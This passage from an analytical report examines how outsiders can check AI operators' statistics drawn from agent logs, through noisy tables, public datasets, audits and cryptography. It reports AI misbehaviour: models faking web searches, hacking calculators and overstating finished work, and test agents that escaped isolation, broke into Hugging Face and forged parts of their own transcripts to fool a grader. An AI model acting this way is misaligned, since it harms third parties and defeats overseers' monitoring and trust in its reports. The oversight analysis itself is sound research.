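Suppose Anthropic had protected its API sample in this way, with no customer contributing more than 1,000 calls and a strict ε of 0.1. The noise on each count would have a standard deviation of about 14,100. The 73% figure would typically move by only about 1.4 percentage points. But the sample contained only about 8,000 irreversible actions, so the noise would make that count, the most important one for safety, unusable. A weaker setting of ε = 1 would cut the noise to about 1,400 and make the count usable.

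Readers can allow for the noise an operator adds to its counts if the operator publishes the size of that noise, but they can't allow for earlier mistakes. If a faulty filter had dropped half of the customers, the noisy counts would be wrong and look just as plausible. Subtotals that don't quite add up would normally be a useful warning sign, but readers should expect them once noise has been added.

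The last option is to release made-up logs, which nobody needs to protect. Researchers can also test a method on them because the right answer is known. To test their measure of duplicated data, Yu and colleagues built files in which every block appeared five times. Their method gave 5.0 on each file, while a simpler method that many people would try first gave between 1.6 and 2.4. They also replayed one scripted agent run through seven frameworks and found that the data left on disk ranged from 188 KB to 1,254 KB. Anyone can repeat this without a model or an internet connection.

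An operator could test its judge model in the same way, by publishing a few hundred invented conversations with the correct labels. Outsiders could then confirm that the model works on clear cases and see where it fails. They would learn nothing about how common those cases are in production, because whoever wrote the conversations chose how many of each kind to include.

Synthetic text can distort even measurements that don't seem to depend on what the text means. SemiAnalysis fills its stripped sessions with synthetic tokens before replaying them. Many servers save time by having a small model guess the next few tokens, which the main model then accepts or rejects. The main model accepts guesses at a different rate when the text is synthetic, so SemiAnalysis has to force the acceptance rate to a value it measured on other coding tasks.

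### Which checks survive

The forms of release differ in what they open to outsiders, and an operator can combine them.

| Release | What a reader can check | What a reader must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis code | Whether the calculation fits the definitions; what it gives on other logs | That the operator ran this code on the stated logs |
| Labelling prompts | What each label means; the judge's errors on other logs | The judge's errors on the original logs |
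| Aggregate tables | Arithmetic and consistency | How the operator chose, filtered and labelled the records |
| Logs without content | Timings and counts, under the reader's own definitions | Anything that depends on the text; what the collector missed |
| Noisy tables | Large totals, within a known margin | Small counts; errors made before the noise |
| Synthetic logs | Whether the instrument finds a known answer | How often the behaviour occurs in real use |

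Partial release lets readers check a study's arithmetic and definitions and reuse its instrument on other logs. Checking the sampling, the completeness of the data or the accuracy of the labels on the original corpus would require comparing the published material with records that readers have never seen.

Completeness is the easiest of these to improve. If an operator states what share of its records the analysis left out, readers can put bounds on the rate in the full set. If m is the missing share and r is the published rate, the full rate must be between r(1 − m) and r(1 − m) + m. If the analysis behind Anthropic's 73% left out 5% of the relevant calls, the true share of calls labelled as having a human in the loop would be between 69% and 74%. If it left out 40%, the share could be anywhere from 44% to 84%. Readers would have to take the operator's word for m, but publishing it would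 not expose customers or prompts, and an operator that can count the calls it analysed can usually count the ones it excluded.

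## Can outsiders get the answer from public material?

An operator may decline to publish even the share of calls it left out. But outsiders need no permission to use public chats, public code repositories, surveys of developers, or logs of their own agents. Each source gives an estimate, though it is hard to know how far that estimate is from the figure in the operator's logs.

### Old public chats in place of private ones

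The best-tested substitute is WildChat, a public dataset of one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Researchers collected it by giving people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to the release of their chats. In June 2026 OpenAI tested whether outsiders could use it for deployment simulation. In this method, a newer model rewrites the last reply in old conversations and a judge counts the misbehaviour.

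In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) drew about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had five OpenAI models (o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) each write a new final reply. A judge based on GPT-5 labelled the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tools. The researchers then compared the resulting rates with those in each model's real ChatGPT traffic, estimated from roughly 200,000 or more conversations per model. With 100,000 replies, a behaviour that occurs three times in 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once, so the method can easily miss anything much rarer.

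Williams and colleagues' main result covers only GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Rates from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for rates simulated from recent private conversations. A true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically come out as about 24 or 4 with WildChat, and as about 18 or 6 with private data. Rates from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

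A much simpler method, assuming that GPT-5.4 would match GPT-5.2's production rates, might have done as well. Across the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues list, its estimates would have been off by a factor of about two on average. The comparison is rough because the 2.44 figure averages over three models and a slightly different set of categories. But it suggests that an operator could help outsiders at least as much by publishing its production rates for one model as by pointing them to WildChat.

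Assuming that production rates will stay the same doesn't work when a model does something new. Earlier production rates couldn't have predicted calculator hacking, the sham web searches that began with GPT-5.1. But the model did it about as often on public WildChat conversations as in real use.

### Hidden reasoning and agent-related failures

OpenAI's judge had access to the model's private reasoning, which outsiders generally can't see. Both publications therefore report results for when the judge was given only the replies and tool calls. Their figures differ because they cover different models.

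| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Mean error on misalignment categories, judge sees reasoning | 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| The same, reasoning hidden | 3.1-fold | 4.0-fold |

Hiding the reasoning made the predictions somewhat worse on average in both cases, though Williams and colleagues found the difference was not statistically significant. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model sounds more certain than its reasoning warrants.

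The choice of models mattered more than the reasoning. If the 2.5 and 3.6 figures are simple averages over the same categories, the errors for o3 and GPT-5 must average about 5. An outsider who applies the method to a new model can't tell in advance whether the error will be that large.

The method did worst on the behaviours closest to agent work. Sheahan and Carroll class six of the 19 categories as agent-related: misrepresenting finished work, promising background tasks, fabricating facts, lying about tools, calculator hacking and concealing uncertainty. The raw errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. That figure can't describe a typical case, because 95% of all the predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. A few very large misses probably pull the average up, and an outsider couldn't tell which predictions were that far off.

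WildChat contains little that resembles agent work. About 67% of the sampled conversations had two user messages or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The production rates also came from ChatGPT, where far fewer conversations involve agent work than in Codex. The test therefore doesn't show how inaccurate estimates from WildChat would be for a coding agent's traffic, but the error could well be larger.

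### A test that outsiders can't repeat

Judging from the design, readers have to rely on figures from OpenAI's closed logs to know how accurate the public method is. Anyone can download WildChat and generate new replies, but calculating the 2.44 also requires the production rates, which come from those logs.

The WildChat test also had advantages that an outsider wouldn't have. OpenAI generated the replies with the same safety systems that surround its models in ChatGPT, and used judges that it had already validated. An outsider who uses the API may get different replies and would have to build a judge. The only advantage OpenAI removed was access to reasoning, so outsiders may get a larger error than the published one.

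There are no production rates to compare with for other companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. Eleven models appeared in both, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order in both rankings.

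The two tests agree strikingly well, but neither measures real use. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may be picking up a model's general quality. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge reversed only five of 105 pairs, but the replacement, o3, was also an OpenAI model, so the swap would not have revealed a preference shared by both judges. WildChat may also favour OpenAI's models, since it consists of conversations with older OpenAI models.

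### Coding sessions that developers publish

Outsiders can now read real coding-agent sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects them from developers who had installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves an agent's transcripts alongside the code. The September 2026 release contains almost 18,000 sessions by 589 users, with 229,000 prompts and two million tool calls. The researchers removed personal details and passwords but kept the conversations, so readers can apply their own definitions to the text. For example, someone could run Anthropic's labelling prompts on these sessions and check the labels by hand.

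About 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code, which allows a comparison with Anthropic's February study of the same product.

| Measure, Claude Code only | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| 99.9th percentile turn | Over 45 minutes, early January 2026 | 55 minutes, January to September 2026 |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% for newer users, 9% for experienced ones | 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on who writes the code |
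| Turns followed by pushback | No equivalent | About 46% |

In both datasets, most turns are very short and a few last nearly an hour. The interruption rates also seem comparable, since both count turns in which the user stops the agent while it is working. SWE-chat's rate is close to Anthropic's figure for newer users, which is a little surprising because people who install a new tool for recording agents are probably not beginners.

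Missing sessions may explain part of the gap. Entire's logs reach the public repository only when the developer commits code, so a user who interrupts the agent, gives up and discards everything leaves no public record.

Pushback covers messages that correct the agent, reject its work or report a failure after it has finished a turn, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 5% or 9%. The 46% pushback figure is also much less certain than the interruption rate, because the logs mark interruptions directly but a small language model has to identify pushback. On 100 prompts that people had labelled, the model correctly distinguished pushback from other messages 79 times. If it errs equally often on the full dataset, the true rate could be as low as 25% if every error is a false positive, or as high as 67% if every error is a missed case. Baumann and colleagues warn readers not to take such labels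 at face value.

One comparison with Anthropic failed. Claude Code stopped to ask the user a question in only about 3% of SWE-chat turns, which Baumann and colleagues describe as surprisingly far below Anthropic's result. Their example of such a stop is a call to a dedicated question tool. If they counted only those calls, they missed any questions the agent asked in ordinary text, which could explain the gap. Readers can test this only on the SWE-chat side.

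### Who is in the sample?

SWE-chat covers people who work in public and choose to share their sessions. It contains no private company code, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. It also misses abandoned sessions, which makes the agents look more successful than they are. A judge model gave the sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if missing abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero, the average would be 58.6.

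SWE-chat's results also change as the dataset grows. Between the April and September releases, the share of agent-written code that survived into the developers' commits rose from 44.3% to 59.4%, while the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707 and the share of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. The rise could reflect better agents, a different mix of agents or different projects. Readers can investigate by recalculating the rate for Claude Code alone, or for the repositories that appeared in both releases, which they couldn't do with a company's closed figures.

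Other researchers have already looked for misreporting in the SWE-chat sessions. According to Baumann and colleagues, the research group Transluce found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of sessions. OpenAI's nearest figure is for ChatGPT, where GPT-5.4 claimed to have finished work it hadn't in 259.1 of every 100,000 replies. These rates can't be compared directly because the products and definitions differ, and because a SWE-chat session contains about 13 prompts on average, so an agent has many more chances to misreport in a session than in a single reply.

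### Failures that nobody reports

Public bug reports are another source, and they detail failures that companies might prefer not to describe. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, October 2026) compares 1,196 failures from GitHub discussions and code changes with 397 from academic papers. It classifies each failure by its mechanism and the stage of work at which it arose.

The failures recorded on GitHub differ greatly from those reported in papers. Failures of external tools and services make up 26.3% of the GitHub records but 2.8% of those from papers. Planning failures account for 0.7% on GitHub and 8.1% in papers. About 77% of the GitHub failures arose while the agent was carrying out its task, compared with 31% in papers. That gap stayed between 43 and 47 percentage points when the researchers weighted repositories differently, dropped the ten largest or merged repeated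 reports.

Such checks show that a few large projects didn't create the gap, but they can't show what did. A broken connection produces an error message that a developer can paste into a bug report, while a poor plan may produce only a mediocre result and so may be less likely to be reported. Li and colleagues warn that their evidence can't show whether a failure went unreported or never happened, and that readers shouldn't treat their percentages as estimates of how common failures are.

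This problem is particularly serious for misreporting. If an agent falsely claims that its tests passed and the developer believes it, the developer has no failure to report. More convincing false claims are therefore less likely to appear in the public record. Developers also rarely open a discussion to say that an agent worked, so bug reports don't show the total number of runs. Without that total, a count of 1,196 failures is compatible with almost any failure rate.

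Public evidence can disappear too. By the time of the study, 49 of the 467 GitHub items that contained failures had been deleted or moved. Li and colleagues keep the extracted records in a replication package, which protects later readers from some of this loss.

### Asking developers

Surveys can reach operators that publish nothing about their agents. In Pan and colleagues' study of deployed agents, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. Interviews also gave the teams' reasons for keeping runs short, which logs rarely contain. The tasks were complex, the agents' plans were unpredictable, or users couldn't wait.

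The 68% comes from 60 answers. A random sample of that size would have a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. This sample was not random, because Pan and colleagues distributed the survey at agent conferences, through an online course and on professional networks, and they expect that respondents lean towards their own contacts. All the questions were optional, and 26 of the 86 deployed systems in the study had no answer to this one. The share would be 48% if all 26 ran longer than ten steps, and 78% if none did.

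The survey and Anthropic's API figures are also hard to compare because they weight systems differently. The survey counts each system once, whether it serves a hundred people or a million, while the API figures give more weight to busier agents. Both could be right if most systems have little autonomy and most actions come from the few that have more.

A survey answer may also describe how a team designed its agent rather than what the agent did. A developer who set a limit of ten steps knows the limit, but may not know how often users approve another ten without looking. Pan and colleagues present their results as qualitative evidence of practice rather than fixed estimates of prevalence, and are pursuing direct audits of deployed systems as a follow-up. The answers date from July to October 2025, so they describe agents from about a year ago.

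### Logging one's own agents

An organisation that wants full access to an agent's logs can record its own staff's sessions. METR did this with 5,305 coding-agent transcripts, and its judge model's estimates of time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x.

Researchers in this position can read every session, ask the user what happened and rerun the analysis with another judge. METR published its judge's prompt, so any organisation that keeps its own transcripts can repeat the measurement on them.

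The estimates are harder to interpret than the range suggests, because people choose which tasks to give an agent and presumably favour those where it helps most. They may also use it for work they would otherwise have skipped. If an agent takes ten minutes to build a chart that would have taken two hours by hand, it is twelve times faster. But if nobody would have made the chart by hand, the organisation has spent an extra ten minutes to get it, and no time has been saved. A large time saving per task can therefore come with a much smaller gain in output.

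The staff of an AI evaluation group are also unusual users. Their sessions can show what skilled users who know the models well can do, but they are weak evidence of how often a typical customer steps in. More transcripts from the same people would make the estimate more precise but not more representative.

### Traces without an owner

Outsiders can avoid choosing participants by looking for the traces that agents leave in public. The largest collection, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), contains 932,791 pull requests (proposed code changes) that five coding agents had written by 1 August 2025, across 116,211 GitHub repositories. For 33,596 of these, from projects with more than 100 stars, it also includes the reviews, comments and code changes. It doesn't include the prompts or the agents' tool calls.

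*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) is a pre-registered study of 465 pull requests from the collection. The researchers fixed one version of the dataset and verified its hash when they downloaded it, so anyone can repeat the study with exactly the same input, which closed logs don't allow. They limit their conclusions to agent-written changes in fairly popular open-source projects.

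Outsiders first have to recognise a public trace as an agent's work. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), AIDev relies on bot accounts, labels added by the agent's platform, and markers in the commit data. Copilot and Devin post through their own bot accounts. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code post through the account of the developer who launched them, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026). If a developer removes the marker, or copies the agent's code into an ordinary change, the work looks human.

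This may help explain why public sources disagree so much about which agents people use. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes the first version of a dataset in which Codex accounted for 90% of 456,535 pull requests. Claude Code wrote only 459 of the 33,596 pull requests in the later curated set, or 1.4%, yet it supplies 69% of the sessions in SWE-chat. The two sources cover different dates, and SWE-chat's recording tool supported Claude Code first, so neither percentage reliably measures market share.

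The account that an agent uses can also distort a measure of supervision. In the curated set, 39.7% of the pull requests received a review or comment from an account other than the author's. When a developer comments on the work of an agent they launched, the comment counts if the agent was Copilot, because the author is a bot, but not if it was Claude Code, because the author is the developer's own account. A developer may also have read every line before posting and left no public sign of it. The 39.7% therefore doesn't measure the share of agent work that a person checks.

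Attribution is even harder when agents don't identify themselves. In a 2026 case, outside researchers found agent activity on a public wiki but had only circumstantial evidence of who was behind it. A wiki's edit history can show what an account wrote and when, but not which model produced the text, what instructions the model had or whether a person approved each edit. Confirming those details would have required someone with access to the operator's logs.

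## Can an auditor admitted in confidence replace replication?

An operator that can't publish its logs can still show them to a few people who promise to keep them private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies already open confidential records to financial auditors, possible buyers and product-testing laboratories. The public then gets the auditor's findings instead of the data, so the value of the findings depends on what the auditor could check and who set the terms.

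### What an auditor can check

| What the auditor does | What this can reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the operator's code on the stored logs | Slips in arithmetic or copying; code that doesn't match the published method | Wrong labels; a convenient choice of filter or unit |
| Re-analyses the raw logs with a different instrument | The judge model's errors; how much the result depends on definitions | Sessions or events that never reached the logs |
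| Checks how the operator collected the logs | Missing or altered records; blind spots in the collector | Anything outside the operator's systems, such as a customer's later review of the agent's work |

Rerunning the code takes the least effort of these, and it is reproduction in the strict sense. It would probably have caught the copying error in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 registration, but not the judge model's mistakes.

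To find those mistakes, the auditor has to read raw logs and label them independently. This doesn't take much reading if the behaviour is common. An auditor who labelled 1,000 randomly chosen Anthropic tool calls by hand could estimate the share with a human in the loop to within about 2.8 percentage points.

Rare behaviours are much harder to audit. OpenAI's judge flagged calculator hacking in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. An auditor could quickly read the flagged replies and see how many were real, but finding cases the judge missed means reading unflagged replies. If the auditor read 10,000 of those and found no cases, they could say with 95% confidence only that the judge misses fewer than about 30 cases per 100,000, so the true rate could still be nearly double the published one. At two minutes per reply, this would take more than eight weeks of full-time work.

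To check whether the logs are complete, an auditor needs something to compare them with. This could be a record the operator keeps for another purpose, such as customer bills. An auditor could also run some sessions through the product and check whether the logs record them correctly. This test would have exposed the adapter in Gao's experiment that recorded no skill use in 42 Codex runs.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, make a similar distinction in accounting terms. An audit checks a company's statements against its records, while assurance also examines the process that produced those records. They tried their assurance procedure on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing. They don't try to show that a better process causes better results, so an operator with tidy procedures may still publish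 a wrong number.

### Economists and other people's data

Economists often use tax records or company accounts that they aren't allowed to share. Cascad, a French certification agency, reruns their code. If the data are confidential, its reviewer works inside the secure system that holds them, compares the output with the results in the paper and certifies the match. The American Economic Association, which publishes several leading journals, excuses authors from depositing confidential data but still asks for their code and an explanation of how other researchers can apply for the data.

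A certificate of this kind doesn't show that the analysis was sensible, but a sceptical economist can often apply for the same records and analyse them differently. The records usually belong to a tax office or statistics agency with no stake in the paper. A company that operates AI agents owns the logs and publishes the figure about itself, so a sceptic has to ask that company for access.

### Independence by permission

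Meta let outside academics study Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. They planned 17 papers, and the first four appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in 2023. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's independent observer, followed 350 online meetings and carried out 41 interviews with members of the Meta and academic teams. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he told Hendrix (2023) that he considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model.

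The academics controlled the research design, the interpretation and the framing of the papers. Meta paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. They never held the raw data on individual users, because Meta gave that access only to its employees. They could check the code and watch on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran it. Meta could refuse an analysis on privacy or legal grounds, and it didn't let them invent new platform features to test.

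This arrangement depends on outsiders knowing what to ask for. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything more. One group of academics asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta said no. After *Science* had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the academics could have used network data, and another paper in the project turned out to have some. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was reticence or a misunderstanding. An auditor of agent logs could easily have the same problem, since it is hard to request a table without knowing it exists.

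Meta also influenced the order of the papers. Its researchers recommended finishing the platform experiments first and told Wagner that these were the least likely to show large effects. Finishing them first was also practical, because they were easier to analyse than studies that needed survey data too. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Wagner suggests that Meta's business interests may have influenced the project at some points. But he found that Meta mostly kept its promises, according to the university's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*.

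The order mattered because of how Meta used the results. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, presented the four papers as further evidence that Meta's platforms alone don't cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to this interpretation, as Hendrix and Wagner discuss, and Wagner agreed with the journal. The academics had at least persuaded Meta to hold Clegg's statement until the papers came out. Even if each paper was accurate, seeing those four first could give readers the wrong impression.

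### How much confidence an audit should give

Brundage and colleagues propose a system of audits for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Auditors would use private information to verify the companies' safety and security claims. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
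| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mainly assesses a particular system | The best of current practice; proposed as the baseline |
| AAL-2 | Sees more private information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses the whole company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted | Not yet feasible |
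| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor needs more access as the level and scope of the audit increase. This can include access to the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Checking a published statistic would need less. An auditor can recount how often a human was involved without seeing the model's weights, but needs the raw logs and some way to establish that the operator has handed over all of them. According to the proposal itself, though, no auditor can yet rule out deception by a determined company.

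Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own metrics, disclose their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period before joining a company they might have audited. Audit findings should lapse when the system changes enough to undermine them. Claude Code changes so often that a certified figure might soon be out of date.

Several of the authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that assess AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits. The proposal does include some protection against poor auditors, through a body that could withdraw their accreditation.

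### Two accounts of the same closed logs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public reports of AI incidents usually omit the records that would explain them, such as an agent's written reasoning or browser history. An incident in July 2026 was a rare exception. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software when agents it had meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages. They escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

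On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The same day, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published a joint analysis of the agents' behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three researchers had spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

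METR wants more access than this for a full investigation. According to The Decoder, METR's list includes running every model involved and searching the training data for similar behaviour. OpenAI let the team use GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack, but not the internal research model that played the largest part. OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from using that model. The team couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to request each dataset.

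### How METR found the missing logs

OpenAI first gave the team about 80 transcripts and soon added about 200 more. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR wanted to know how much of the agents' activity these transcripts covered, and could compare them with the messages the agents had sent one another.

The team drew 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. With so few messages, the true share could have been from 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the check on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some that the search had missed, it estimated the true share at roughly 30%.

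For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, which it had selected with a simple rule that covered every agent known to have used the main message board during the incident. This time METR traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the set. Many transcripts had gaps, so METR estimates that the final data contain a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

The fuller set changed what METR could report. METR learned that agents had successfully faked parts of their own transcripts, and it could work out the order of events. It also found that what it had taken for a project phase was an agent's name.

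Transcripts selected for signs of intrusion also can't be used to calculate what share of agents took part in the attack, because most of them come from agents that probably did. In the final data, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board (58%) joined the attack. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so only a few per cent of all agents took part.

### Doubtful logs and a doubtful judge

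The agents had a reason to falsify their records, because they believed an automated grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contain faked tool calls, in which the log shows one command but the computer ran another. All the fakes it found were small and obvious experiments, though it can't exclude subtler ones. An auditor who only re-analysed the logs would accept those entries as true. Any operator whose agents can write to their own logs should expect an auditor to ask where the authoritative copy is kept and whether an agent could change it.

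The auditors also had doubts about GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of their analysis because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read. The model came from the company under investigation and had taken part in the attack. One of the analysis agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR noticed no deliberate deception but isn't confident it would have caught any.

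The figure of 700 attackers also came from a classifier based on this model, so it is inferred from labels. A model from another company would have avoided the conflict of interest but might have required sending OpenAI's logs to a competitor. A model that the auditor runs on its own machines would avoid both problems if it were good enough.

### Where the accounts agree and differ

Both accounts identify the internal research model as the main attacker and link the attack to very hard or impossible test tasks. They also agree that the agents were wrong about the grader, which never checked how they had obtained an answer. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR got its data from OpenAI, and OpenAI used METR's work in its own analysis.

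Hugging Face's own records provided some stronger corroboration. OpenAI reports that some of the login credentials it recovered from its agents matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Production agents also act on other organisations' systems, so an auditor could use those organisations' logs to help check the operator's.

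The accounts differ most on motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, since they already had a way to produce the answers. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that METR found learning about the grader to be the most common reason agents gave for joining.

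OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the attacks. But it adds that, in many cases, agents kept attacking after they had the answer because of what they believed about the grader. The two explanations may describe different stages of the same attack, or different agents. To find out, someone would have to label each agent's motive under an agreed definition. Even then, an agent's written reasoning might not reveal why it acted.

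METR cites an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break in the intended way. OpenAI reports that, before the incident, its models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. If both figures are right and apply to the same tasks, the models had produced correct answers to some tasks that had no legitimate solution. Neither account discusses this. It could have happened, because the grader accepted any correct answer, but the creators' estimate could also be too high. Only the logs of the earlier runs would show which explanation is right.

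Some of OpenAI's most reassuring claims fell outside METR's investigation. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. METR had agreed not to assess safeguards, so its report does not confirm this. OpenAI also improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident, so a good result on the same incident is less impressive.

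These logs came from a test that had reduced safeguards and involved no customers. OpenAI says that with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt, the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than 100-fold. Outsiders can't replicate that figure either, but a large difference is plausible. The case therefore shows how confidential access to logs can work, but it provides little evidence of how often customers' agents misbehave.

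### Who sets the terms?

METR took no fee from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI also raised METR's usage limit tenfold between the first and last visits, which let the team analyse more than it otherwise could have. Refusing payment can also limit who is able to do this work. Wagner told Hendrix that the academics in the Meta project relied on their universities' resources, which researchers in many other countries don't have. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

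OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six resembled ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The questions did not cover the wider pattern of incidents or the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI also chose the period, from 26 June to 13 July, although the agents' unauthorised messages began in May, according to its own report. Nothing suggests that METR's answers are wrong, but they are not an assessment of the whole affair.

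OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms of METR's work. It allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. It stands by those conclusions, but admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and editing decisions.

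An earlier pilot had similar problems. METR explains in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies, and it calls for clearer standards on what they must disclose. According to a reader's comment on the report, METR acknowledges in a footnote that companies could leave the process at any time without public notice. If so, a company could withdraw when the findings looked bad, and the published audits would be more favourable than the full set. Announcing each audit when it starts would prevent this by making withdrawals visible, as a trial registry does for unpublished trials.

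### Could a second auditor repeat the work?

Replication normally lets an outsider challenge a result without permission. A confidential audit would come closer to allowing this if a second auditor could repeat it, but METR couldn't fully repeat even its own work. It did not rerun some of its early experiments on the final dataset. It no longer remembers what some early searches looked for, and it lost track of which agent wrote one passage it quotes, because it hadn't saved the details before leaving OpenAI's offices. OpenAI also had part of one method removed from the report to protect its intellectual property.

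These lapses are understandable in six days of work on an enormous dataset, and METR discloses them, but a second team would have only a partial record to follow. OpenAI repeated the test for missing transcripts, the only important check that anyone other than METR repeated. In this case the result counted against OpenAI's own selection of data, which makes it more credible.

An operator could make a second audit possible by keeping a frozen copy of the logs along with the first auditor's prompts, code and labels. All of this could stay on the operator's premises. The second auditor should be free to draw a new sample and use a different judge. The operator would need to copy production logs before their normal deletion deadline, and might need customers' permission to keep their data longer.

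### From invitations to rights

Access of this kind may become more common. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders working inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. These evaluators could see how the company collects its logs, instead of receiving a selection after an incident. But they would depend on the company's goodwill every day. The pledges will mean more if the evaluators can choose their own questions and publish unfavourable answers.

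Some laws give outsiders access without a company's invitation. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. These powers focus on model providers, so they may not cover a business that builds its agent on another company's model. In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 is due to require outside scrutiny of AI developers from 2028.

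Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a right to replicate. Researchers propose a study of risks to society in the EU, and a national regulator decides whether they qualify for access to a platform's data. They must disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. The platform can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it doesn't choose the researchers or their questions. A second team can apply for the same data. However, Article 40 covers only online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which generally means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most production agents work inside companies or for much smaller groups of customers, so it gives researchers no right to those agents' logs.

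## Can cryptography prove a statistic without showing the logs?

Even where the law gives outsiders no access, an operator can publish evidence about logs that it keeps private. Three cryptographic tools make this possible:

- A commitment is a short fingerprint of the logs. If the operator publishes it and later edits a log, the two no longer match.
- A zero-knowledge proof lets anyone check that a stated program gave a stated result on the committed data, without revealing the data.
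- A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a processor. The hardware encrypts what is inside and signs a statement of which software ran there.

### Checking a rate against a commitment

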